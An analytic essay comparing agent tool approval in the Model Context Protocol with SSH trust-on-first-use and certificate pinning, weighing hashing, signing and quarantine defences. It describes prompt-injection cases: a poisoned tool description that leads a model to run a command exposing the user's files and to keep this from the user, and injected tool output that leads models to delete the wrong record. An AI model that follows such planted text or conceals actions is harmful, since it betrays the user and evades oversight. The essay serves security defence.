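# Trust on first use as the implicit security model of agent tool approval

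## What a user accepts when approving a tool server

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that do things like read a file or send an email. Outside parties supply many of these tools. Users commonly approve a tool, or the server that offers it, only once, and every later call relies on that approval. Security researchers have likened this to trust on first use, in which a program accepts an unknown party's identifier at first contact, stores it, and flags any different identifier presented later. SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, has worked this way for decades, with some well-documented failures. How much of SSH's history applies to agents depends on how closely approving a tool resembles storing an SSH key.

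Most of the evidence concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard by which agents discover and call tools on outside servers. In *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out that these servers are usually programs that people install and run on their own computers. Others run remotely, and the user reaches them at a web address. The client is the application, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, that connects the agent to tool servers and asks the user for approval. (The specification calls this application the "host" and uses "client" for a connector inside it, but many writers ignore the distinction.) By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context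 Protocol, 2026).

### From installation to the tenth call

A user finds Skylark, an invented weather forecast server, in a registry, which is a public catalogue of tool servers. She adds it to her client by pasting a launch command into a settings file or clicking an install button. For one-click installation, the Model Context Protocol's security requirements require clients to show the exact, full command, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for an explicit click. At this point, the user agrees to let a stranger's program run on her machine.

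The client then connects. Connections used to open with a handshake in which client and server exchanged versions and capabilities. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed it, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records, and each request now carries that information itself. So the client can go straight to a message named `tools/list`, to which Skylark replies with its tool definitions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant chapter of the specification, lays down what a definition contains. The parts that matter most are a name, a description in plain language, and an input schema, which sets out in machine-readable form the arguments that the tool takes. Skylark has one tool:

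```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Get the weather forecast for a place. Use this whenever the user asks about rain, wind or temperature.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "place": { "type": "string", "description": "Town or postcode" }
    },
    "required": ["place"]
  }
}
```

The client adds this text to the model's context, which is what the model reads before it produces its next words. Many clients do this when they connect to the server, before the user has approved any tool call.

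Later the user says she is going to Lyon tomorrow and asks whether she needs an umbrella. The model, having read the tool's description, produces a call to `get_forecast` with "Lyon" as the place. If the client asks for approval, it shows a dialog before sending the call. The user sees an obvious name and a harmless argument and picks "always allow". The client sends the call, Skylark returns a few lines of text, and the model uses them to write an answer.

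Over the next two weeks, calls two to nine run the same way but without the approval dialog, and so does the tenth. By then, the client has restarted several times, fetching the tool list again each time, and Skylark's author has published two new versions. Nothing makes the client check that the tool definition used for the tenth call is the same one that was in place when the user clicked to approve.

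### Why a description works as an instruction

In ordinary software, a description is documentation for programmers, and the program runs the same even if the description is wrong or missing. A tool description also goes to the model, which uses it to decide which tool to call and when, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Honest authors therefore include instructions in their descriptions. The guide's example for a code search tool includes an instruction to use it for finding where a function is defined, and Skylark's "use this whenever" is the same kind of instruction.

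The model receives these directions in the same stream of text as the user's request and cannot reliably give the two different authority. Willison writes that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this weakness by planting text where the model will read it, so that the model follows the text as if the user had written it.

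*Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows how a tool's description alone can expose a user's files. The example tool supposedly reports on the user's workstation. Its description says that the user runs an obscure operating system, nearly identical to Linux, on which every command needs a certain prefix. The prefix is actually a command that opens the user's home directory to everyone on the machine. The description adds that the model doesn't need to mention this to the user. The clients and models that the firm tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction while using other tools. A dialog guarding calls to the poisoned tool would not have prevented this, because the attack didn't require calling that tool.

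Those tests date from April 2025, and current models may well resist such crude text, but the general weakness persists, at least in cheaper models. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction to delete a tax record in the output of a harmless tool that lists notes. Four of the five low-cost models tested deleted the record in 479 of 960 runs, though the user had asked to remove a different note. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. The planted text was in a tool's result rather than its description, but the model receives both as text from the server.

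The user may see very little of this text. The security company Invariant Labs noted that clients typically show people a simplified version of what the model reads. In the tests behind its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Cursor's confirmation dialog showed a short tool name and hid part of the arguments. Someone who approves Skylark through such a dialog bases her decision on a name, but she also lets in a stranger's text, which the model will consult every time it considers what to do next.

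### What one approval covers

"Approving a tool" can mean approving a whole server, one tool permanently, or a single call, and these differ in how many future calls they cover. Adding a server to the client approves every tool on the server's list, including tools not yet written, unless the client asks again about individual tools or calls. Choosing "always allow" for a tool covers every later call to it, with whatever arguments the model chooses, though some clients end the permission with the session. Approving a single call covers one action with one set of arguments, which the user can judge if the dialog shows them in full. That approval doesn't carry over to later calls, so a tool that changes needs new approval to run, although its changed description still enters the model's context.

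*Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which proposes a finer-grained scheme, describes existing agent frameworks as either offering a choice between "Allow Once" and "Always Allow" or letting the model decide when to request approval. Users who tire of frequent prompts settle for lasting permissions, which then cover later and riskier calls without further prompts.

The approval dialog a user sees, if any, depends on the client and its settings. *ProdPilot* (2026), which describes a system for deploying software, reports connecting the same server to three code editors in September 2026. Cursor didn't ask for approval. VS Code asked once for each tool and let the user apply the answer to the whole session. Devin, the editor formerly named Windsurf, asked on every call. Two days later, running a different model, Cursor asked only before its first call.

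The most common default in open-source software is to ask the user nothing after a server is added. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 popular applications and developer kits and found that 7 prompt before an ordinary MCP call, while 32 have no approval step unless someone configures one. Of the remaining two, one relies on safety labels that the server attaches to its own tools, and the other on a language model used as a classifier. Half of the 32 are developer kits, whose makers leave approval to whoever builds the finished application. The other half are finished applications, 16 of the 25 in the study, and by default their users consent only when they add the server.

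Closed-source applications seem to require human approval more often than open-source ones. Yao and colleagues paired each application with a sample of destructive tools, meaning tools that can delete data, send messages, move money or run commands. In 60.7% of the pairs with open-source applications, the model could use the tool without human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, which the researchers judged from documentation, lowered the figure to 47.5%. These are shares of possible pairings under default settings, so they do not measure how often real calls go unapproved.

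The current Model Context Protocol specification, the revision of 28 July 2026, recommends more than most of these clients do. It states that a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a tool call, and recommends that applications ask for confirmation and show the user a tool's inputs before the call. In internet standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation and "MUST" an obligation. An overview page from Model Context Protocol is worded more strongly, stating that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but by the page's own convention a lower-case "must" has no formal force, and the page acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce the principle.

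### A list that can change

Tool servers change often, mostly for good reasons. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, describe them as ordinary software packages that ship new releases every few days. One of their examples is Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also accepted a `shell` argument, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, and nothing suggests the change was malicious. But a user who had limited the tool to certain commands, assuming one interpreter, could no longer rely on that limit.

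The protocol permits such changes, since a server's tool list "MAY" differ from one day to the next. Since July 2026 the list must not vary between connections or as a side effect of other requests, although it may depend on the permissions attached to the user's login. A hostile server can break this rule. The client can keep a copy of the list for the period the server specifies, which is five minutes in the specification's example, and can subscribe to change notices. A notice doesn't include what changed, so the client has to fetch the list again to find out. The specification's chapter on tools neither requires nor recommends that the client compare the new definitions with the approved ones, or that it seek re-approval by asking the user again when an approved tool has changed.

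A rug pull is a hostile change to a tool or its definition after the user has approved it. Suppose Skylark's author adds a claim to the tool's description that forecasts improve if the model supplies the user's appointments for the week, and adds a free-text field named `context` to the schema to hold them. The tenth call then sends the user's appointments to Skylark's author, while the user gets a forecast as she did the other nine times.

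Definitions of the term differ. Invariant Labs meant a server that alters a tool's description after approval. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, includes any malicious change in what an approved tool does, which data it touches or which permissions it needs, if the user is not asked for consent again. Its example is a wallpaper program, still labelled version 1.0, that begins to search the user's documents for financial keywords and upload the files. This broader meaning covers attacks that a client cannot detect by comparing tool definitions. A client that kept the old text can notice if Skylark's description grows by a sentence, but not if Skylark's author leaves the definition unchanged and starts selling a log of everyone's travel plans.

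### How trust on first use came into it

SSH users face a related problem, since they too connect repeatedly to a machine that their software initially had no record of. At the first login, the SSH program receives the machine's host key, the public key that identifies the server. It shows a short fingerprint of the key and asks whether to continue. The user types "yes", often without checking the fingerprint against anything, and the program stores the key. At every later login, the program compares the key it receives with the stored one. If they match, the login proceeds without a question. If they differ, the program warns that someone may be impersonating the machine and typically refuses to connect until the user removes the old key.

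In an early warning about changing tools, on 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs advised clients to pin servers and their tools, for instance by storing a hash, a short digest that changes whenever the text does. It compared the problem with PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where a harmless package can later turn harmful. Eight days later, Willison observed that some clients showed a tool's description at the start but did not notify users when it changed. He called on clients to do both, which amounts to trust on first use, though he did not use that term. The early warnings did not compare the problem with SSH's treatment of host keys.

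Trail of Bits supplied the name on 21 April 2025, when it recommended "trust-on-first-use (TOFU) validation for MCP servers", with an alert whenever a new tool appears or a description changes. That July, the firm released a program that sits between client and server and blocks altered tools until the user has reviewed them (*We built the security layer MCP always needed*, 2025).

In all of these texts, storing and comparing is a fix for something clients at the time lacked. Those clients asked the user to accept once, as trust on first use does, but did not object when something later changed. An SSH program that worked this way would remember that the user once typed "yes" for a machine with a given name, and would then accept any key for that name.

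Descriptions of what a client should store also vary somewhat. Trail of Bits' overview page, *Model Context Protocol*, defines trust-on-first-use pinning much as an SSH user would, as recording a server's certificate or cryptographic fingerprint so that later connections reach the same server. The firm's own program stores the text of the server's instructions and tool definitions. In the Skylark case, only a check against the stored description would detect the rug pull, because the author and address are unchanged and the certificate would still pass.

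## How trust on first use works in SSH and certificate pinning, and what it assumes

SSH replaced remote-login programs such as telnet, which did nothing to stop an attacker on the network from posing as the server. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) describes two ways for a client to recognise the right server. An authority that every client trusts could certify each server's host key, or each client could keep its own list of which key belongs to which name. No such authority was widely available, so the protocol allows a client to accept a key unchecked at the first connection and save it for later connections. The designers knew this weakened the protocol and advised against making it the default. They allowed it because they expected people to avoid anything harder to use, and "no improvement in security is gained if the new solutions are not used".

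### The first login and later ones

Suppose a user logs in to `build.example.org` for the first time. Her client and the machine agree on encryption, and the machine sends its public host key with a signature over data unique to the session. Making that signature requires the matching private key, so an attacker in the middle gains nothing by passing on the machine's real public key. But he can send his own key and sign with that.

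The client looks for the name in a file called `known_hosts` and finds nothing, so it shows the user the fingerprint prompt, of which Oracle's *Working With known_hosts* gives an example. Ylonen and Lonvick suggest checking the fingerprint by telephone or some other outside channel. If the user types "yes", the client adds a line to the file with the name, the type of key and the key itself:

```
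build.example.org ssh-ed25519 AAAAC3NzaC1lZDI1NTE5AAAA...
```

Only after this does the user's password, if she uses one, go to the machine.

At later logins, the client silently compares the server's key with the stored one and refuses to connect if they differ. To connect, the user then has to delete the stored key, which makes the client treat the server as unknown again. Red Hat's *Event Sequence of an SSH Connection* advises contacting the server's administrator before deleting the key, and also before the first connection.

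A setting named `StrictHostKeyChecking` makes the client stricter or looser. The manual for OpenSSH, a popular SSH program, gives four main values, here from the copy that the operating-system project NetBSD publishes:

| Setting | Unknown host | Known host with a changed key |
|---|---|---|
| `yes` | Refuses until the user adds the key by hand | Refuses |
| `ask` (default) | Asks the user, then stores the key | Refuses |
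| `accept-new` | Stores the key without asking | Refuses |
| `no` | Stores the key without asking | Connects, with some restrictions |

With `yes`, someone has to obtain every key in advance, so the client never trusts a key merely because it came first. With `accept-new`, the client accepts a new server's key without asking but still refuses the server if its key later changes. With `no`, the client still keeps its list of keys but doesn't refuse a server whose key fails to match. Among other restrictions, it still disables password logins after a mismatch so that an impostor can't collect the password, according to IBM's *Host key checking*.

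### How a trusted server introduces a new key

Servers sometimes need new keys because an algorithm has become weak or because someone may have copied the private key. The original protocol gave servers no way to announce a new key. *Host key update mechanism for SSH*, a draft standard (Miller, 2026), explains that an unannounced new key looks the same to a client as an attacker taking over the connection.

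In *Key rotation in OpenSSH 6.8+*, the OpenSSH developer Damien Miller (2015) announced a way for clients to learn a server's new host keys. After the user logs in, the server sends a list of all its host keys. The client asks the server to prove that it holds the private halves of any keys the client hasn't stored, which the server does by signing data tied to the current session. The client then stores the new keys and can delete old ones that are no longer on the list. An operator can therefore offer the old and new keys together for a while before retiring the old one.

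The first version had no such proof, and two readers of Miller's blog found an attack on it. A hostile server could list another server's public key as its own. When the user next connected, the hostile server could forward her connection to the other server. The key would match, so her commands would run on the other server without her knowing.

Requiring proof closed this hole but made another part of the plan unworkable. Miller had suggested that operators keep reserve keys in a safe for emergencies and list the public halves in advance, but a server can't sign with a key that is locked away. So users still see the warning when an operator has to replace a key suddenly. They also see it if they don't happen to connect during the overlap.

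OpenSSH now learns keys this way by default in ordinary configurations, but only from a server whose key the client already trusts or the user has just accepted. The feature doesn't protect a user who accepted an attacker's key at the first login, because the attacker can use the same procedure to add more keys. Miller (2020), in *UpdateHostkeys now enabled by default*, therefore treats the feature as almost entirely separate from `StrictHostKeyChecking`, which governs whether the client accepts a key initially.

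### The same rule for websites

Websites already identify themselves with certificates, in which a certification authority vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name. Authorities usually form a chain, in which a root authority certifies an intermediate authority's key and the intermediate authority certifies the site's key. A browser accepts any valid chain that leads to an authority it trusts, so one careless or hacked authority can help an attacker impersonate almost any site.

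HTTP Public Key Pinning, which browsers have since dropped, let a site reduce this risk by limiting which keys a browser would accept for it. Evans, Palmer and Sleevi (2015), in *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, describe it as a trust-on-first-use mechanism, although the first contact is less blind than in SSH because the browser still checks the certificate. The site sends a header with its pages, such as this one, with descriptions in place of the hashes:

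```
Public-Key-Pins: max-age=2592000;
    pin-sha256="[hash of a key in the site's current chain]";
    pin-sha256="[hash of a backup key]"
```

The `max-age` value is in seconds, in this case equal to 30 days, and the count restarts whenever the browser receives the header again. A visitor who returns every week therefore stays protected, but if six weeks pass between visits, the browser treats the next one as a first visit.

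The browser stores the pins only if the connection had no errors, at least one pin matches a key in the current chain, and at least one pin matches no key in it. The last condition forces the operator to have an unused backup key, whose private half should stay offline. If the operator loses control of the main key, they can switch to the backup without returning visitors noticing. Without a backup, the site could lock those visitors out until their pins expired. However, an attacker who stole the backup key could impersonate the site without failing the pin check.

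On each later visit, the browser hashes every key in the site's validated chain and checks that at least one matches a stored pin. It makes this check before it requests any page, and if no key matches, it must show an error that the user can't override. An SSH user can delete a line from a file and try again, though Evans and colleagues do advise browsers to offer some way of clearing pins.

A wrong pin can lock visitors out of a legitimate site. Suppose the former owner of a domain still has a valid certificate for it and gets visitors' browsers to pin keys that only the former owner holds. Those browsers will then refuse to connect to the new owner's site. Evans and colleagues call this hostile pinning. Among other remedies, they suggest that browsers limit how long pins last, and they consider about 60 days a reasonable balance. A shorter limit would end lockouts sooner but give infrequent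 visitors less protection.

### What a match proves, and what the user has to assume

In SSH, a matching host key proves that whoever answers to a name today holds the same private key as whoever answered the first time. It doesn't prove who that is, or even that the machine is the same, since several servers may share a host key. A certificate pin proves less if the site pins a certificate authority's key instead of its own, because a match then shows only that the same authority vouches for whoever answers.

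For "the same key as before" to mean "safe to connect", five further things have to be true.

Trust on first use assumes that no attacker intercepts the first connection. *Perspectives* (Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, 2008) points out that anyone on the network path at that moment, or on the same wireless network, can supply their own key. The client stores that key and from then on takes the attacker for the real server. To stay hidden, the attacker has to intercept every later connection too. If they miss one, the real server presents its own key, which doesn't match the stored one, and the client raises an alarm about the real server.

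Trust on first use also assumes that the identifier names the right party. SSH stores each server's key under the name the user typed. If she misspells it and someone else has registered the misspelled name, her client will recognise the wrong server at every later login, even if nobody tampers with the network. Domain names can also change owners, so a name that was right last year may be wrong now.

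Next, the client has to store the key and compare it on later connections. The `known_hosts` file normally sits on one computer, so a new laptop has no stored keys to compare against. Website pins also expire. The comparison has to happen early enough to prevent harm, so an SSH client checks the host key before sending the user's password.

A warning about a changed key is useful evidence of an attack only if legitimate key changes are rare. Suppose an attacker intercepts one connection in a thousand, and the server has legitimately changed its key in another one in a thousand. About half of all warnings then signal an attack. If the server has a new key at one connection in ten, the share falls to about 1%, and a user who ignores every warning will nearly always be right. The client detects mismatches equally well in both cases, but a mismatch tells the user much less in the second.

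Finally, trust on first use assumes that whoever holds the key will keep behaving well. If an attacker takes over the server, everything the user does there is exposed, and Ylonen and Lonvick state that "there are no mitigating factors for this". The login proceeds without a warning because the host key hasn't changed. The same happens if the owner turns hostile, or if a thief copies the private key and answers in the server's place. This assumption is fairly often reasonable for SSH, since people mostly log in to machines that they, their employer or a hosting company run.

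### How much protection a stored key gives

A simple model shows why the rule is worth having even though it leaves the first contact open. Suppose that at each connection an attacker is on the network with probability *p*, independently of all the other connections, and that he attacks whenever he can. A client without any memory accepts whatever key it receives. It gets through one connection safely with probability 1 − *p* and through *n* connections with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that it is exposed at least once is

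1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A client that stores the first key and refuses any other is exposed only at the first connection. Suppose an attacker independently intercepts each connection with probability 0.001, which is an illustrative value and not an estimate of how common such attacks are. Over 1,000 connections, a client that doesn't remember keys has a 63% chance of accepting the attacker's key at least once, compared with 0.1% for a client that does. Over ten connections, the chances are 1% and 0.1%.

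The model assumes that the user obeys every warning. If she overrides a fraction *c* of them, later attacks succeed with probability *cp* each, and her total exposure becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *cp*)^(*n* − 1). If she overrides half of them, her exposure rises from 0.1% to 39%. If she overrides them all, it is 63% again. Wendlandt and colleagues likewise point out that a user who assumes every key change is legitimate gets no protection from the stored key.

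Her risk also grows with the number of servers she uses, because each has its own first contact. With 200 servers and the same *p*, the chance of meeting an attacker at one or more first contacts is 18%. Wendlandt and colleagues consider the problem worse on the web than in SSH because people visit so many sites.

The assumption that attacks are independent is probably the least realistic. An attacker who controls someone's home router is there every evening, while most other people may never encounter an attacker. In the extreme case where an attacker is either always or never present, both kinds of client are exposed with probability *p*, and storing the key doesn't help. However, the formula leaves out the benefit of late detection. If attacks are independent, an attacker who succeeds at first contact has a 99.9% chance of being absent from the second, when the mismatch between the real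 server's key and the stored one will reveal the attack.

Trust on first use protects only against attackers on the network. A hostile server takes part in every connection, so remembering its key doesn't reduce the client's exposure.

### Ways to avoid a blind first contact

An organisation that runs its own servers can install one key, its certification authority's, on every client in advance. The authority then signs a certificate for each server. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026) describes a host certificate as containing the server's public key, the names the server may use, the certificate's validity dates, and the authority's signature. A client can therefore recognise a server it has never connected to, and a server can change its key without triggering a warning if it gets a new certificate.

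Running the authority is the difficult part. In his 2015 announcement, Miller considered host certificates useful mostly within an organisation, where somebody already knows which machines are genuine. On the open internet, an authority has to check who is applying, which takes significant and often manual effort, according to Wendlandt and colleagues. Every client also has to trust the authority to be honest and competent for every name it certifies. Website pinning was a response to that dependence.

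Another design publishes key fingerprints in the domain name system (DNS). *Using DNS to Securely Publish Secure Shell (SSH) Key Fingerprints* (Schlyter and Griffin, 2006) defines a DNS record type for them, SSHFP. The client looks up the record for the server's name and compares its fingerprint with that of the key it received. Because an attacker on the network could forge an ordinary DNS reply, the client must not trust the record unless it has a valid signature under DNSSEC, the security extension of DNS.

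If the client consults DNS before its local file of known keys, an operator can introduce a new host key by replacing the DNS record. If the client also requires a record, the operator can revoke a key by deleting it. However, checking the local file first can protect users who type a short name such as `build` and let the computer complete it, as they often do. An attacker who controls the completion could direct them to a different host with a valid DNS record of its own, but the client would detect the change if it had already stored a key under `build`.

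The design moves the user's trust to whoever administers the domain's DNS records. Wendlandt and colleagues object that this administrator takes on the duties of a certification authority and must verify who owns each machine. OpenSSH supports these records but ignores them by default.

Wendlandt and colleagues propose a system called Perspectives, in which at least five computers called notaries, in different parts of the internet, regularly connect to servers and record the keys they present. When a client encounters an unknown or changed key, it requests signed records from several notaries. It accepts the key if enough of those notaries' records show that the server is presenting it now and has done so for long enough. One suggested policy requires three quarters of the notaries to have observed the key for at least a day, and gives the user a severe warning otherwise. Perspectives requires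 no certificates or changes to servers.

How well this works depends on where the attacker is. If he controls the café's wireless network, notaries elsewhere still receive the real key, and the client detects the fraud even at first contact. If he is next to the server, the notaries receive his false key too, and the client is safe only if it requires a key history longer than the attack has lasted. An attacker who takes over a notary might try to invent such a history, so the design has other notaries keep copies of each notary's past records. The version the researchers released did not yet include this protection.

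Notaries can also help when a key changes. If most of them have recorded the new key for weeks, the operator has probably replaced the old one. If some still receive the old key, an attack is more likely. An SSH client's own file of known keys isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

A strict Perspectives client will also reject honest servers that are new or have just changed their keys. An attacker who takes enough notaries offline can block first connections, and a malicious notary can record which servers a client asks about. Perspectives also assumes that the server itself is honest. If the owner turns hostile and keeps the same key, the notaries will still report a long and consistent history.

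## What a tool approval remembers, compared with a stored key

After a first login, an SSH client has a key it can check the server against next time, but an agent's client may keep only a tool's name and a record that the user approved it. The table compares SSH, HTTP Public Key Pinning and tool approval. The last column describes a client that does only what the Model Context Protocol requires, though some clients do more.

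| | SSH | Certificate pinning | Tool approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What identifies the party | A host key, filed under the name the user typed | A key in the site's certificate chain, filed under the domain name | The server's entry in the client's settings, plus the tool's name |
| What the client stores | The public key | Hashes of the site's keys, including a backup | The user's consent |
| When it compares | At every login, before sending a password | At every connection, before requesting a page | Never, beyond looking up the name |
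| What happens on a mismatch | The client refuses by default, and the user can delete the old key | The browser shows an error that the user can't override | No rule covers a changed definition under an old name |
| How a legitimate change arrives | The server announces new keys to clients that already trust it, or the user deletes the old key | The operator switches to the backup key | The server publishes a new tool list |
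| Whether trust expires | No | Yes, after a set time without a visit | At the end of the session or never, depending on the client |

A host key identifies a server because only that server should hold the private half. A tool definition is public text that any other server can copy exactly. Servers also report their own names, but Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify them and that clients should not rely on them for security decisions. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project on pinning tools, the developer jkelly-dev1 demonstrated the problem with two servers, one of which took the other's name and offered an identical tool. When the client stored approvals under the reported name, it applied the original server's approval to the impostor. When the client stored them under the command that launches each server, it treated the impostor as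 unknown, because that command comes from the user's own settings.

An SSH server must prove it holds its key at every login, whereas an agent's client can check a tool's definition only when it fetches the tool list. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains that the server suggests how long a client may keep its copy of the list, but the client may ignore the suggestion. jkelly-dev1 simulated twelve calls, 30 seconds apart, to a server that altered its tool after the first check and had a suggested caching time of five minutes. A client that followed the suggestion made nine calls to the altered tool before detecting the change. A client that kept the list for at most a minute made one, and a client that fetched the list before every call made none. The software kit used in the test accepts caching times of up to 24 hours.

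### Four things an approval can store

Suppose a user approves a tool named `send_mail`, which takes a recipient, a subject and a body. Months later, the server's publisher adds an optional `bcc` argument, with a description that tells the model to fill in a specific archive address "for delivery records". Later still, the publisher changes the server's code to send itself a copy of every message, without changing the tool's definition. Whether the client can detect either change depends on what it stored when the user approved the tool.

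A client that stores only a tool's name accepts the tool once and never checks whether it has changed. Its record is like a `known_hosts` file that lists hosts but no keys. The tool is still called `send_mail` after both changes, so the client detects neither. Cursor's list of pre-approved tools works by name, according to Ameur and colleagues.

Such an approval also doesn't restrict the arguments of later calls, but *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if it commits to exactly the action that runs. SSH's stored key doesn't limit what happens after login either, but in an SSH session the user usually types the commands herself.

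A list of tool names keeps out tools the user never approved. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes connecting an agent to Google's Gmail server with a fixed list that includes `create_draft`. If an attacker's text gets the model to call `delete_everything`, the client blocks the call before anything reaches the network, even if the server offers that tool. But the list would let through a `create_draft` with new arguments.

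The **launch configuration** is the command that starts a local server or the web address of a remote one. A typical command downloads a package by name and runs it. Neither change to the mail tool alters this command, so a client that compares commands finds no difference. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, lists using whatever version is latest, instead of an audited one, as a weakness.

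If the command names an exact version and the package index doesn't let anyone replace a published version, neither change reaches the user until she edits the command. The client doesn't need to interpret either change. But the user also gets no fixes to the server until she changes the version.

An exact version doesn't help with a remote server, because the publisher can change the code behind an unchanged address. Even a local server may load part of its code from elsewhere each time it starts, and *MCP-38* describes an attacker who replaces those files after the approval. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026), which studies approvals in software deployment and coding agents, found that in 296 of 542 commits (recorded changes to a codebase), the approved object stayed the same while files it depended on changed.

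*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore proposes tying approval to a hash of the tool's code and all the packages it uses. If the tool runs on the user's own machine, this would detect the new code that copies mail. The user of a remote server never receives the code, so she can't hash it.

A client that stores **a hash of the definition** detects the `bcc` argument as soon as it fetches the new list. It doesn't detect the copying, because that doesn't change the definition.

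The result also depends on which parts of the definition the client hashes. The `bcc` argument belongs to the input schema, so a hash of only the name and description would miss it. jkelly-dev1 tried 20 ways of computing the hash on eight hostile edits and three harmless ones. Hashing the name alone detected none of the hostile edits, hashing the name and description detected one or two, and hashing the whole definition as it arrived detected up to seven. jkelly-dev1 wrote the edits, so these counts indicate which fields matter, not how common each attack is.

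One edit that only the broader hashes detected marks an argument to be copied into a web request's header. Under the Model Context Protocol, developers should not do this with passwords or other sensitive values, because proxies can read headers. In jkelly-dev1's example, the argument is an access token, and the tool's description stays the same.

None of the 20 methods detected the eighth edit, in which the attacker changed a second document that the approved schema pointed to at another web address. The definition itself stayed byte-for-byte identical.

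Hashing everything exactly as received also raised an alarm on all three harmless edits, one of which only reordered the fields. Sorting the fields and resolving internal references before hashing cut this to one false alarm and still detected seven attacks. Also stripping invisible characters and extra spaces removed the last false alarm, but the client then missed an attack that used invisible characters to change how the description read on screen.

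The client can store the publisher's public key and accept any tool definition signed with the matching private key. This is the option most like storing an SSH host key, because a valid signature shows that the definition comes from the same party. An intruder who takes over the mail server but not the signing key can't sign a definition that includes `bcc`. But if the publisher adds `bcc`, the signature is valid and the client accepts the change.

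Signing the code as well as the definition doesn't change this. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool that read text from scanned pages, but also kept data from earlier calls and added it to the next permitted request. The tool leaked data in all three trials with a client that checked the signature against a stored publisher key.

The table summarises which changes to the mail tool a client would detect.

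| What the client stores | Publisher adds `bcc` | Intruder without the signing key adds `bcc` | Server copies mail, definition unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | No | No | No |
| Launch configuration, any version | No | No | No |
| Launch configuration, exact version of a local server | New release doesn't run | New release doesn't run | New release doesn't run |
| Hash of the whole definition | Yes | Yes | No |
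| Publisher's key, with a signed definition | No | Yes | No |

An SSH client needs to store only the host key because it checks only whether it is talking to the same server. For tool approval, a client must also check whether the publisher is offering the same tool, so it needs a second record. This is also why SSH's method of introducing new keys doesn't work as well for tools. An old host key can authenticate a new one because the client only needs to confirm that both belong to the same server. A publisher's signature on a new tool definition is less useful because it relies on the publisher, whose intentions are in doubt.

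### Designs that add the comparison

*MCP-38* notes that the protocol has no signed definitions, stored hashes or public log of changes. Several projects have added some of these outside the protocol, and they differ most in how they treat the first contact.

Trail of Bits' mcp-context-protector is the most cautious. When the user adds a server, it blocks all the server's tools and withholds their descriptions from the client, so the model reads none of the server's text. The user then reviews the server's instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions in a separate command-line program. Once the user confirms that they trust the server, mcp-context-protector saves the reviewed configuration and unblocks the tools.

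If a tool changes or a new one appears, the program withholds that tool until she approves it. In the mail example, it would withhold `send_mail` from the agent when `bcc` appeared. If the server's general instructions change, the program blocks the whole server. During a review, it makes hidden terminal characters visible and can have a separate model look for planted instructions, as Trail of Bits describes.

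At first contact, the user still has to rely on her own reading of the tool's description. She has one advantage over an SSH user, because she may be able to spot a hostile instruction just by reading it, whereas a key fingerprint is meaningless until she compares it with a copy from somewhere else. But she can't learn from the description who is behind the server or what its code does.

MCPProxy's *Tool-Level Quarantine* describes a program that also sits between client and server but normally skips the first reading. It hashes each tool's name, description and input schema. If the user has added a server as trusted and the program has no earlier hashes for it, the program automatically approves all the current tools and uses their hashes as the baseline. After that, it blocks any changed or new tool until the user approves it, and it can show the old and new text for comparison.

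This is much like SSH's `accept-new` setting. If the first list contains a poisoned description, that description becomes the approved version, and the program will raise an alarm when somebody corrects the description. Servers that an AI client adds are an exception. They start in quarantine, and none of their tools work until the user approves the server.

When the user removes a server from MCPProxy, the program deletes its approval records. Adding the server again creates a new baseline, just as reconnecting to an SSH host does after its line is deleted from `known_hosts`. The user can also tell MCPProxy to accept every later change from a particular server. This resembles SSH's `no` setting, though SSH still disables password logins after a mismatch.

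With SchemaPin, the client stores the publisher's key instead of the tool definition. ThirdKeyAI's *SchemaPin* describes how the publisher signs each definition and puts the public key in a file at a standard address on its website. When the client first encounters one of the publisher's tools, it fetches the key, checks the signature and stores the key. It uses the stored key from then on and asks the user before trusting a different one. The publisher can also list keys that clients should no longer accept. According to ThirdKeyAI, a newer version lets the client compare the key with a fingerprint in the DNS. This is similar to the SSHFP records for SSH.

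So the client trusts whoever controls the website when it first fetches the key. It also assumes that the site belongs to the right publisher, which is no safer than assuming that an SSH user typed the right host name. The DNS record helps if an attacker has taken over the website but not the domain's DNS.

ThirdKeyAI's example of an attack SchemaPin prevents is a popular file manager that gains a function for secretly uploading files. ThirdKeyAI says verification would fail and the user would get an alert. That is true if the attacker lacks the signing key. But if the file manager's own publisher adds the function, they can sign the new definition and SchemaPin will accept it, so it would not protect against the publisher in the mail example.

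A failed check doesn't always stop the tool, either. MockLoop's *SchemaPin Integration Guide*, for a product that includes SchemaPin, lists "warn" as the default mode. In this mode, the program logs a warning and the tool runs anyway. The user has to select "enforce" to block it, whereas SSH refuses to connect by default when its check fails.

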